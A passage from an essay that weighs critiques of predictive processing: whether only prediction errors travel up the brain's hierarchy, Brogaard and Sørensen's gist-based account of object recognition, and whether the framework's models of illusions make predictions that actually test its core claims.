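Predictive processing makes more specific claims about the brain than about illusions. In its standard form, downward predictions suppress the activity they explain, and only prediction errors travel up. Litwin and Miłkowski consider the evidence for suppression questionable, because signals from higher areas often strengthen activity in lower ones. Some supporters also propose that hallucinated voices arise when high-level beliefs excite the sensory areas, which downward signals could not do if they only suppressed activity.

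Brogaard and Sørensen, in *Predictive Processing and Object Recognition*, dispute the second claim. They argue that recognition begins when the brain extracts the gist of a scene, meaning its coarse layout and outlines. People can recognize a familiar scene in about 36 milliseconds, but may need up to about 75 for a single object without a background. In brain-scanning studies they review, blurred pictures with only coarse information produced more activity in part of the frontal cortex than pictures with only fine detail. The activity was also greater when the blurred picture could show many things. They take this as evidence for a fast pathway that sends forward a rough outline, which the brain uses to generate hypotheses. The first signal would then describe the image itself, not an error in a prediction.

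If supporters call the first signal an error relative to whatever the brain expected before the picture appeared, they need to say how it would differ from a plain description of the picture. Otherwise, the claim that only errors travel upwards can't be tested.

Brogaard and Sørensen accept that context shapes perception. In one of their examples, people looking at a street scene with two identical blurred blobs see the upright one as a pedestrian and the one on its side as a car. They suggest that the brain compares a rough outline with stored examples. This would also suit the power socket, whose outline might match a face before any detail arrives. Detailed information could then correct the first guess, which fits the finding that the brain responds to illusory faces as objects within about 250 milliseconds. On this account, prediction contributes to recognition but begins after an ordinary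 upward signal.

### Judging the models instead of the framework

Clark has also defended a more modest position, in which predictive processing is a set of tools for building models and each model's exact meaning depends on how it is used. Litwin and Miłkowski sympathize with this position. They call its supporters "scruffies", in contrast to the "neats", who think all of cognition comes from minimizing uncertainty. They suggest that scruffies could avoid some problems by limiting the theory to perception and action. The theory would then still include seeing faces in noise and feeling that one is moving a dot, but not judging whether a medicine works, so it would no longer cover all the errors it was supposed to unite.

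A framework can be worth keeping if its models make predictions that could easily have been wrong, and some do. Andersen's model implied that expecting beings in an empty forest would matter more than fog or fear, whereas other theories gave fear a central role. Bays's model tied the size of an illusion to the variability of people's estimates. Litwin and Miłkowski themselves praise the mathematical models of psychosis for making such predictions. Some of those models implied that people with schizophrenia would learn unusual priors from the visual world. When two studies in 2019 found no such difference, one of the teams called for revising the models.

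However, a model's success supports the framework only if the prediction came from the framework. Andersen's prediction follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption that instructions change people's priors. Bays's prediction follows from Bayes' rule and efficient coding, a separate theory about how the senses use limited resources. Neither depends on the framework's distinctive claim that levels of the brain exchange predictions and errors, so both would be the same in a brain that calculated its estimates in one step.

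To test that claim on pareidolia, researchers would have to specify in advance how an illusory face should change the signals between brain areas, and which pattern would contradict the theory. They would also need a rival theory that predicts the contradictory pattern, such as one in which a face detector sends its response straight up the hierarchy. To test the claim on the illusion of control, they could disrupt people's predictions about their own movements without changing the goal or the outcome. If people still felt just as much in control, prediction would not be what produces that feeling.
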